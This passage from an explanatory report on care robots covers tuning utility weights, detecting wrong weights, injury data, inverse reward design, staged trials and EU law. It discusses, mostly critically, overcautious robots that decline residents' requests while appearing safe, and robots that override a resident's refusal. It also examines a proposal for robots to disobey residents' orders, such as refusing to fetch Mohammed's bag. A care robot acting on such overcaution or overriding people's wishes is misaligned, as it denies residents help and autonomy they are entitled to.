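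The study also compared personal settings with ones chosen to differ from what the person wanted. This suggests that people notice, and probably dislike, settings that are far from their preferences, but a care home would want to know whether personal settings beat a sensible default. Canal and colleagues did not measure force, time or how well the robot did the task, and they acknowledge that using able-bodied participants limits what the study can show about care. They also did not test whether a finely tuned weight improves anyone's care.

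### When to refit

Fitted weights go out of date. Tucker and colleagues (2020) mention that preferences may change over time, but leave the problem to future work. An engineer can refit the weights on a schedule, such as once a month, and whenever something relevant changes, such as the resident's health or medicines. If the robot has a new washcloth or force sensor, the engineer should check before refitting whether it still applies the same force at the same setting, because the resident may be reacting to the change in the machine while their preferences remain the same.

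A changed preference is hard to tell from a noisy answer. Someone who prefers the slow wash 75% of the time will choose the fast one in a quarter of all comparisons, so a single fast choice doesn't show that the preference has changed. Suppose the resident with 15 slow choices in 20 now chooses the fast wash in six of the next ten. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two sets of answers directly, gives a probability of about 11% for a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. Assuming a true rate of exactly 75% would give only a 2% probability of six or more fast choices, but this overstates the evidence because the 75% is an estimate from just 20 answers. The engineer should keep asking before concluding anything.

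Repeating the same pair of washes is the most useful check. If the resident contradicts an answer given ten minutes earlier, the cause is noise or perhaps the order of the washes, which the robot can test by swapping them. If the answers agree within each day but reverse from one week to the next, the preference has probably changed. Noise also tends to affect every kind of question, while a real change may affect only one. A resident with a newly sore shoulder might reverse every answer about speed but still give the usual answers about how much the robot should talk. If the answers reverse only in the mornings, a model with a separate weight for mornings is better.

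The program can also count old answers less. With a half-life of four weeks, an answer counts half as much after four weeks and a quarter as much after eight. A resident who answers five questions a week would then never have more than the equivalent of about 31 fresh answers. The weights can follow a real change within a couple of months, but they never become much more certain than they were after the first few weeks. The robot should obey a request to slow down during a wash at once, and the program can work out later what the request implies about the weights.

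## Finding and limiting the harm from wrong weights in care

A robot's weights can be wrong for a resident because the resident's preferences have changed, because the weights never suited that person, or because an engineer chose them to offset a physics error. Staff see only the effects of a wrong weight, such as a bruise, an unwashed back, or repeated needless calls to a nurse. The table lists six errors that an engineer can check for.

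| Error | What happens | Warning sign | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force counts too little | The robot works fast and presses hard | Skin marks, flinching, peak forces just below the hard limit | Repeat the task on an instrumented dummy with a higher force weight and see whether the robot can still finish |
| Caution counts too much | The robot hesitates, withdraws or does nothing | No injuries, but staff finish most of the tasks | Stage situations where someone clearly needs help, such as a dummy starting to slip |
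| Health overrides refusal | The robot keeps asking, reports the resident or carries on after a "no" | Residents hide pills or avoid the robot | Count how often the robot proceeds after a refusal when little is at stake |
| Autonomy overrides danger | The robot waits while someone needs help | Long silences before an alarm | Stage an emergency after an order to stay away |
| An average weight meets an unusual person | One resident gets the wrong treatment every day | The robot predicts everyone's choices well except one person's | Test the predictions for each resident on answers left out of the fit |
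| Illness has changed a preference | A familiar setting starts to bother the resident | Answers reverse after a diagnosis or a new medicine | Repeat an old comparison on several days |

An overcautious robot is easy to miss because its safety record looks excellent. If it declines half the lifts residents ask for, it will probably cause about half as many injuries. Staff should therefore divide injuries by completed tasks and separately count the requests the robot left undone.

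A robot may pass a test of whether it respects refusals only because it never intervenes, so each such test needs a counterpart that checks whether the robot responds to danger. Ramanayake and Nallur describe seven situations that could serve as a starting set. In one, a monitoring robot follows a resident who visits a bedridden neighbour, and it must either lose sight of the resident or film the neighbour. In another, a resident has refused close-up filming at night, and the robot cannot tell from across the room whether the sleeper is moving. They also warn that needless alerts can take a care worker away from someone who needs help more, and that handling every scenario well would not prove a robot ethical.

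Designers can sometimes reduce a conflict between values instead of weighing them against each other. Zhong and Schmiedel explain that after caregivers and medical staff disagreed about filming in the bathroom, researchers designed software that analyses joint movements without storing camera data. When a fall detector takes away less privacy, the decision depends less on the exact weight given to privacy.

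### A sensitivity test

A sensitivity test shows which decisions depend on a doubtful weight. The engineer varies each weight over its plausible range and lists the decisions that change. One weight can stay fixed at 1, since only the ratios between weights affect the decisions.

In this invented example, a robot compares each intervention with doing nothing, which scores 0:

U = h − w_a·a − w_s·s

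Here h is the expected benefit to health, a is 1 if the robot goes against the resident's wishes and 0 otherwise, and s is staff time in minutes. The autonomy weight w_a is probably about 4 but could be anything from 2 to 7. The staff-time weight w_s is probably about 0.2 but could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Intervention | h | a | s | Score | Varying w_a | Varying w_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
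| Report a missed painkiller | 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 | No change | No change |
| Report missed blood pressure tablets | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | Flips above 5 | Flips above 0.4 |
| Report missed insulin | 20 | 1 | 5 | 15 | No change | No change |
| Enter the bathroom against orders | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Flips below 3 | No change |
| Call a nurse to finish a wash | 3 | 0 | 10 | 1 | No change | Flips above 0.3 |

Better weights would not change the decisions about painkillers and insulin, so the engineer should save the residents' time for other decisions. For example, the engineer could ask each resident in advance about reports on blood pressure tablets.

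Varying one weight at a time can miss combinations that reverse the decision. If w_a is 4.8 and w_s is 0.3, the report on blood pressure tablets scores −0.3, although neither change alone would reverse the decision. The engineer can also draw both weights at random from their ranges and count how often the robot reports the missed tablets. If all values in each range are equally likely, it does so in half of the draws, which the single score of 1 does not show.

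The estimates behind h need the same treatment. Suppose the 3 for the bathroom is a 3% chance that the resident has collapsed, multiplied by a benefit of 100 from finding them in time. At a 5% chance, the score rises to 1 and the robot goes in. If the resident has collapsed, staying outside loses 96 points, which is far more serious than the score of −1 suggests. The engineer should therefore list the worst outcome of each decision next to its score.

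The test is quick for a planner, but an ordinary policy needs retraining for each set of weights, so engineers can test only a few. In both cases, the test can't detect a term missing from the utility function, because that term has no weight to vary.

### What injury reports show

Rehabilitation robots are a good place to look for real harm because they hold and move patients for whole training sessions. Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2020), in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait robots, which move a patient's legs while a harness carries part of their weight. Of the 50 studies, which covered 985 people, 18 reported adverse events and 32 reported none. The researchers counted more than 169 events related to the devices, or about 17 per 100 people trained. Because many reports were incomplete, they could only narrow the number of people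 affected to between 79 and 124.

Most of these events were injuries to the skin and underlying tissue, or discomfort there. Bessler and colleagues trace them to pressure and sideways force from cuffs and harnesses. They attribute the next most common kind, injuries to muscles and joints, mainly to poor alignment between the robot's joints and the patient's. They also cite an earlier review of wearable exoskeletons that found reports of two bone fractures in MAUDE, a United States database of problems with medical devices, and attributed both to misalignment.

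Other reviews report similar harm. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found that only 36 of 87 studies gave information on adverse effects. In one study, three patients fell. Two were starting to walk with crutches, and the third fell while moving between sitting and standing, which the study attributed to mechanical programming errors. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* covers 38 studies, in which most adverse events were mild, such as skin redness and tired muscles. They often appeared when people first wore a device or after training intensified, and staff could usually manage them by adjusting the device or its settings.

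Some of those adjustments may have corrected a poor trade-off between progress and comfort, but a therapist's choice of intensity is not a weight in a utility function. The causes named in these reviews are mostly mechanical, with one programming error, and none is a wrong weight. This is only weak evidence that wrong weights are harmless, because a report of a sore knee and a misaligned joint does not show whether the software also allowed too much force in exchange for faster walking. The published trial record is too limited to show how often wrong weights hurt people. Recall notices and regulators' databases may contain other cases, but they would help only if they included this detail about the software.

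Counting entries in an incident database can also mislead, because an entry may record a possible future risk rather than an injury. OECD's *South Korean Hospitals Launch AI-Driven Brain-Robot Rehabilitation Device Project* (2026) is one such entry, about an exoskeleton still in development. Some harm involves no contact. In March 2026, a humanoid robot on a street in Macau startled an older woman, who went to hospital as a precaution, according to The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’* (2026). The person in charge of the robot said it had waited behind her and was running on programmed instructions under remote supervision. The robot was promoting an education centre, not providing care, and the account does not suggest that a utility function caused the incident.

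Harm from a decision may be even harder to find. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) describes the Hyodol doll, which reminds older people to take medicines and notifies relatives when its sensors detect an emergency. If such a device's alarm threshold were too high, it could miss a fall, and the injury report would probably record the fall but not the missing alarm.

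An engineer who has the robot's logs can separate the causes of an injury in four steps:

1. Compare the movement the software commanded with the movement the robot made. A large difference points to a mechanical or control fault.
2. Compare the robot's estimates with the true values. If it predicted 12 N but pressed with 30 N, its sensing or physics was wrong.
3. Recompute the scores with the true values. If the harmful action still scores highest, the cause is probably a wrong weight or a missing term.
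4. Check how people fitted and used the robot, because a badly placed cuff can injure someone even when the software works correctly.

These steps suit a planner. For a trained policy, the engineer also has to check whether training included similar conditions. If it did not, the policy may have chosen the harmful action even though the reward function ranked it low.

Even injury scores depend on weights. To compare devices, Bessler and colleagues gave mild events 1 point, moderate events 4 and severe events 10, then averaged the points. They state that they chose these numbers arbitrarily. Suppose one device causes only moderate events, while another causes 70% mild and 30% severe events. Their averages are 4.0 and 3.7, so the second device looks safer. If severe events counted 12 points instead of 10, the second average would be 4.3 and the first device would look safer.

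### Protections and their costs

A hard limit on measured force works whatever the weights are, but it can prevent useful help. If steadying someone who stumbles takes 60 N and the limit is 35 N, the robot can't prevent the fall. Engineers therefore need separate limits for different tasks and parts of the body, and pain thresholds from healthy adults are only a rough guide to setting them. A force limit also can't prevent harms that don't involve force, such as a needless report to the nurse.

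Compliant hardware, such as padding or springs in the joints, reduces the force of a collision. In the earlier example, a robot arm moving at 0.45 m/s hit a forearm with 35 N. Padding as stiff as the forearm's tissue would halve the combined stiffness and lower the peak force to about 25 N. But padding makes the hand's position less precise, and it has to stay clean and dry around wash water. If the robot keeps pressing until it reaches a target force, padding spreads that force but does not reduce it.

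Stopping on request protects people from errors nobody predicted. But standing still is not always safe, as AIREC's halts showed, so engineers have to define a safe stop for each task, such as withdrawing the cloth during a wash. They should also make sure that stopping doesn't affect the reward, because if an interrupted wash scores less than a finished one, training may favour a robot that hurries past the point where people usually object.

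A robot that asks the resident when it is uncertain uses up some of their patience. In the sensitivity example, suppose w_a is equally likely to be 2 or 7. Reporting the missed tablets then scores 3 or −2, for an average of 0.5. If the robot asks first, it can report only when the resident would accept it, which raises the average to (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Asking is worthwhile if the resident's annoyance lowers the score by less than 1 point. For a decision that recurs every week, asking once on a calm day and storing the answer is better. Asking does not help if the resident has collapsed and cannot answer.

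#### Inverse reward design

The robot can also treat its own reward function with suspicion. In inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned earlier, the written weights w̃ count as evidence about the true weights w only for the situations the designer had in mind:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". P(w) is how plausible the weights w were beforehand. φ(w̃) lists how much of each term the robot collects on average in the designer's situations when it follows the written weights w̃. β is high if the designer chooses rewards carefully. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. A set of weights is plausible if the behaviour produced by the designer's reward would have scored well under it.

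Suppose a designer wrote a washing reward for people with healthy skin, and the robot now meets a bandage. The designer's situations included no bandages, so the bandage entry in φ(w̃) is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The written reward is therefore equally likely whether the true weight for touching a bandage is 0 or −10. Wiping straight across the bandage earns 10 points of progress, so it scores 10 if the weight is 0 and 0 if the weight is −10. Going around earns 8 points and scores 8 either way. A robot that chooses the action with the best worst case goes around.

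Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated landscape where the designer had forgotten that lava might appear, and the cautious robot planned routes around it. The same caution would make a washing robot avoid a harmless tattoo it had never seen. The worst case also needs a common reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change the worst case without changing which actions that reward favors. If the reference point is inaction, the robot rejects every action that might turn out worse than inaction, so it may never help.

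Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer forgot, but it also depends on the simulator being accurate in the situations the designer considered. In the earlier support example, the engineer raised the force weight to 1.1 because the simulator underestimated force. From that choice, the method would infer that the true weight is probably between 1 and 1.5, although the right value was 0.5.

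### Refusing an order

Sometimes the danger comes from the person's own instruction. Ramanayake and Nallur raise the case of a bedridden user who orders a robot to drop him from a balcony. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, propose that a robot should be able to refuse such orders. They take the idea from guide dogs, whose trainers teach them to disobey unsafe commands. Their proposal has five steps:

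1. **Global objectives.** The robot has constant aims, such as keeping people safe and healthy.
2. **Local objectives.** It works out what the person wants now.
3. **Plan recognition.** It infers how the person means to get it.
4. **Consistency check.** It compares that plan with the global objectives.
5. **Mediation.** If they conflict, it explains the problem, offers an alternative or refuses.

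Their example is Mohammed, a resident with breathing problems and depression who misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. The robot offers chewing gum instead. When he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke, declines, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. A visitor who made the same request might get only a short explanation of the smoking ban.

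Mohammed's insistence is weak evidence that he wants cigarettes. Suppose half of such requests are for cigarettes and half are for a phone, and 90% of each group would insist after being offered gum. The chance that he wants cigarettes is still 50% after he insists. It would rise only if people who want a phone insisted less often. If 45% of them insisted, for example, it would be 67%. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might hold a phone and that the robot's beliefs may be wrong.

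They also acknowledge the deeper problem that their approach assumes Mohammed shares the robot's aim of keeping him healthy, when he may prefer to smoke. The consistency check does not settle this conflict, because fetching the bag could harm his lungs and refusing could worsen his depression, and somebody still has to weigh these harms. The designers decide when the robot should disobey, but the proposal gives no explicit guidance for residents whose aims conflict.

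A mistaken refusal would also take the most freedom from the residents who depend most on the robot. A resident who can walk may fetch the bag anyway, but for someone who cannot leave the bed, the refusal has the same effect as taking the bag away.

These objections are stronger against a general power to disobey than against refusing the balcony order. Zhong and Schmiedel describe focus groups in which older adults and carers put autonomy first except where safety was at risk, which gives some support for such exceptions. A cautious version of this power would let the robot refuse only when its own action would probably cause serious harm, and would let the resident appeal to a member of staff. The robot should never refuse an order to stop. Being allowed to decline an order also doesn't permit the robot to do something the resident has forbidden, such as entering a bathroom after being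 told to stay out.

### Staged trials

Engineers can limit the damage from undiscovered errors by exposing people to the robot in stages. The rules below are one possible design for a robot that washes or lifts people. "Stop" means halting the trial until the team has found and fixed the cause, and "pause" means reviewing the data before going on.

| Stage | What it tests | Rule for stopping or pausing |
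|---|---|---|
| Instrumented mannequin | Force, balance, safe stopping and staged emergencies | Stop after any drop, any force above the hard limit or any failed stop command |
| Healthy volunteers | Response to real movement, and whether people can stop the robot easily | Stop after any injury that needs treatment or any failed request to stop. Pause if forces are more than 20% above those on the mannequin |
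| Care recipients, with staff beside them | Comfort, refusals and whether the help is useful | Stop after any severe injury or any action that continues after a refusal. Pause when a third resident shows skin marks the next day, or when staff have to finish more than a quarter of the tasks |

The mannequin should be as heavy as the people the robot will lift, unlike the 15 kg one that AIREC carried. It cannot resist, tense up or dislike being touched. Healthy volunteers can, but their safety is weak evidence that frail people will be safe. None of the studies of healthy people in Bessler and colleagues' review reported an adverse event, but only 14 of the 985 participants were healthy. Between 8% and 13% of all participants had an event. At that rate, there would be a 15% to 31% chance that none of the 14 had one.

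The pause rule for skin marks shows what a small trial can detect. Suppose the last stage begins with 20 residents. If a robot marks 5% of residents, the rule pauses the trial 7.5% of the time. If it marks 20%, the rule pauses the trial 79% of the time, so the trial misses about one such robot in five. A stricter rule would catch more of them but would also pause more trials of good robots. Showing that serious harm is rare takes thousands of trials, so monitoring has to continue after the last stage.

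The rule about unfinished tasks exists because an overcautious robot would pass every test based on injuries. If the team moves a weight outside its tested range during the last stage, it should try the new setting on the mannequin before using it with a resident.

### Standards and law in October 2026

The current edition of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots outside industry and medicine, dates from 2014. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed its replacement as a final draft that had been in the approval phase since July 2025. ISO says the new edition covers physical contact between people and robots, and functional safety, which concerns whether safety-related controls work when needed. Its summary does not mention people's preferences. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen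 and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had developed relevant standards for the care use of robots that mainly talk to residents.

European law is changing in steps.

| Rules | Robots affected | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machines, including many physical service robots | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in its Annex III | For example, robots that recognise emotions | 2 December 2027 |
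| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Medical devices, such as many rehabilitation robots | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Machines with high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 |

The Machinery Regulation will replace a directive from 2006, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Its requirements, which EUR-Lex publishes, include several that bear on a robot with adjustable weights:

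- The manufacturer must assess risks, including foreseeable hazards from behaviour that changes as the machine learns.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- The control system must prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings, even during learning, where the change could create a hazard.
- Software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
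- An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and must trigger protective movements where necessary.

The rule on settings in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* seems to allow a robot to learn a resident's preferences, as long as no weight it can reach creates a hazard. The recorded data serve only to prove compliance to an authority that asks for them, so a care home that wants to trace an injury needs its own logs. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess any safety component that itself learns and changes its behaviour.

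The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to minimise discomfort and psychological stress for the operator, but a resident whom the robot is washing may not count as an operator. A separate rule on moving parts covers psychological stress from interacting with the machine. Neither rule requires the manufacturer to find out how much a resident minds one thing compared with another.

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the Act's high-risk requirements and exempted machinery from most of them. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards developed under the AI Act, as EUROGIP explains. Medical devices did not get the same exemption,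 and the industry group DIGITALEUROPE complains in *AI omnibus* (2026) that their makers still face two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit where product law already gives equal protection.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A weight that sets how much a robot talks would probably not qualify, but a force weight could if a wrong value might injure someone.

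None of these laws specifically requires evidence that a robot's weights match the preferences of the people it assists. The AI Act comes closest, because the technical documentation it requires for high-risk systems includes what the system is designed to optimise, how much its parameters matter, and the assumptions its designers made about the people it is meant for. A manufacturer could meet that requirement by stating that autonomy has a weight of 4 and explaining why, without asking any residents what they prefer.
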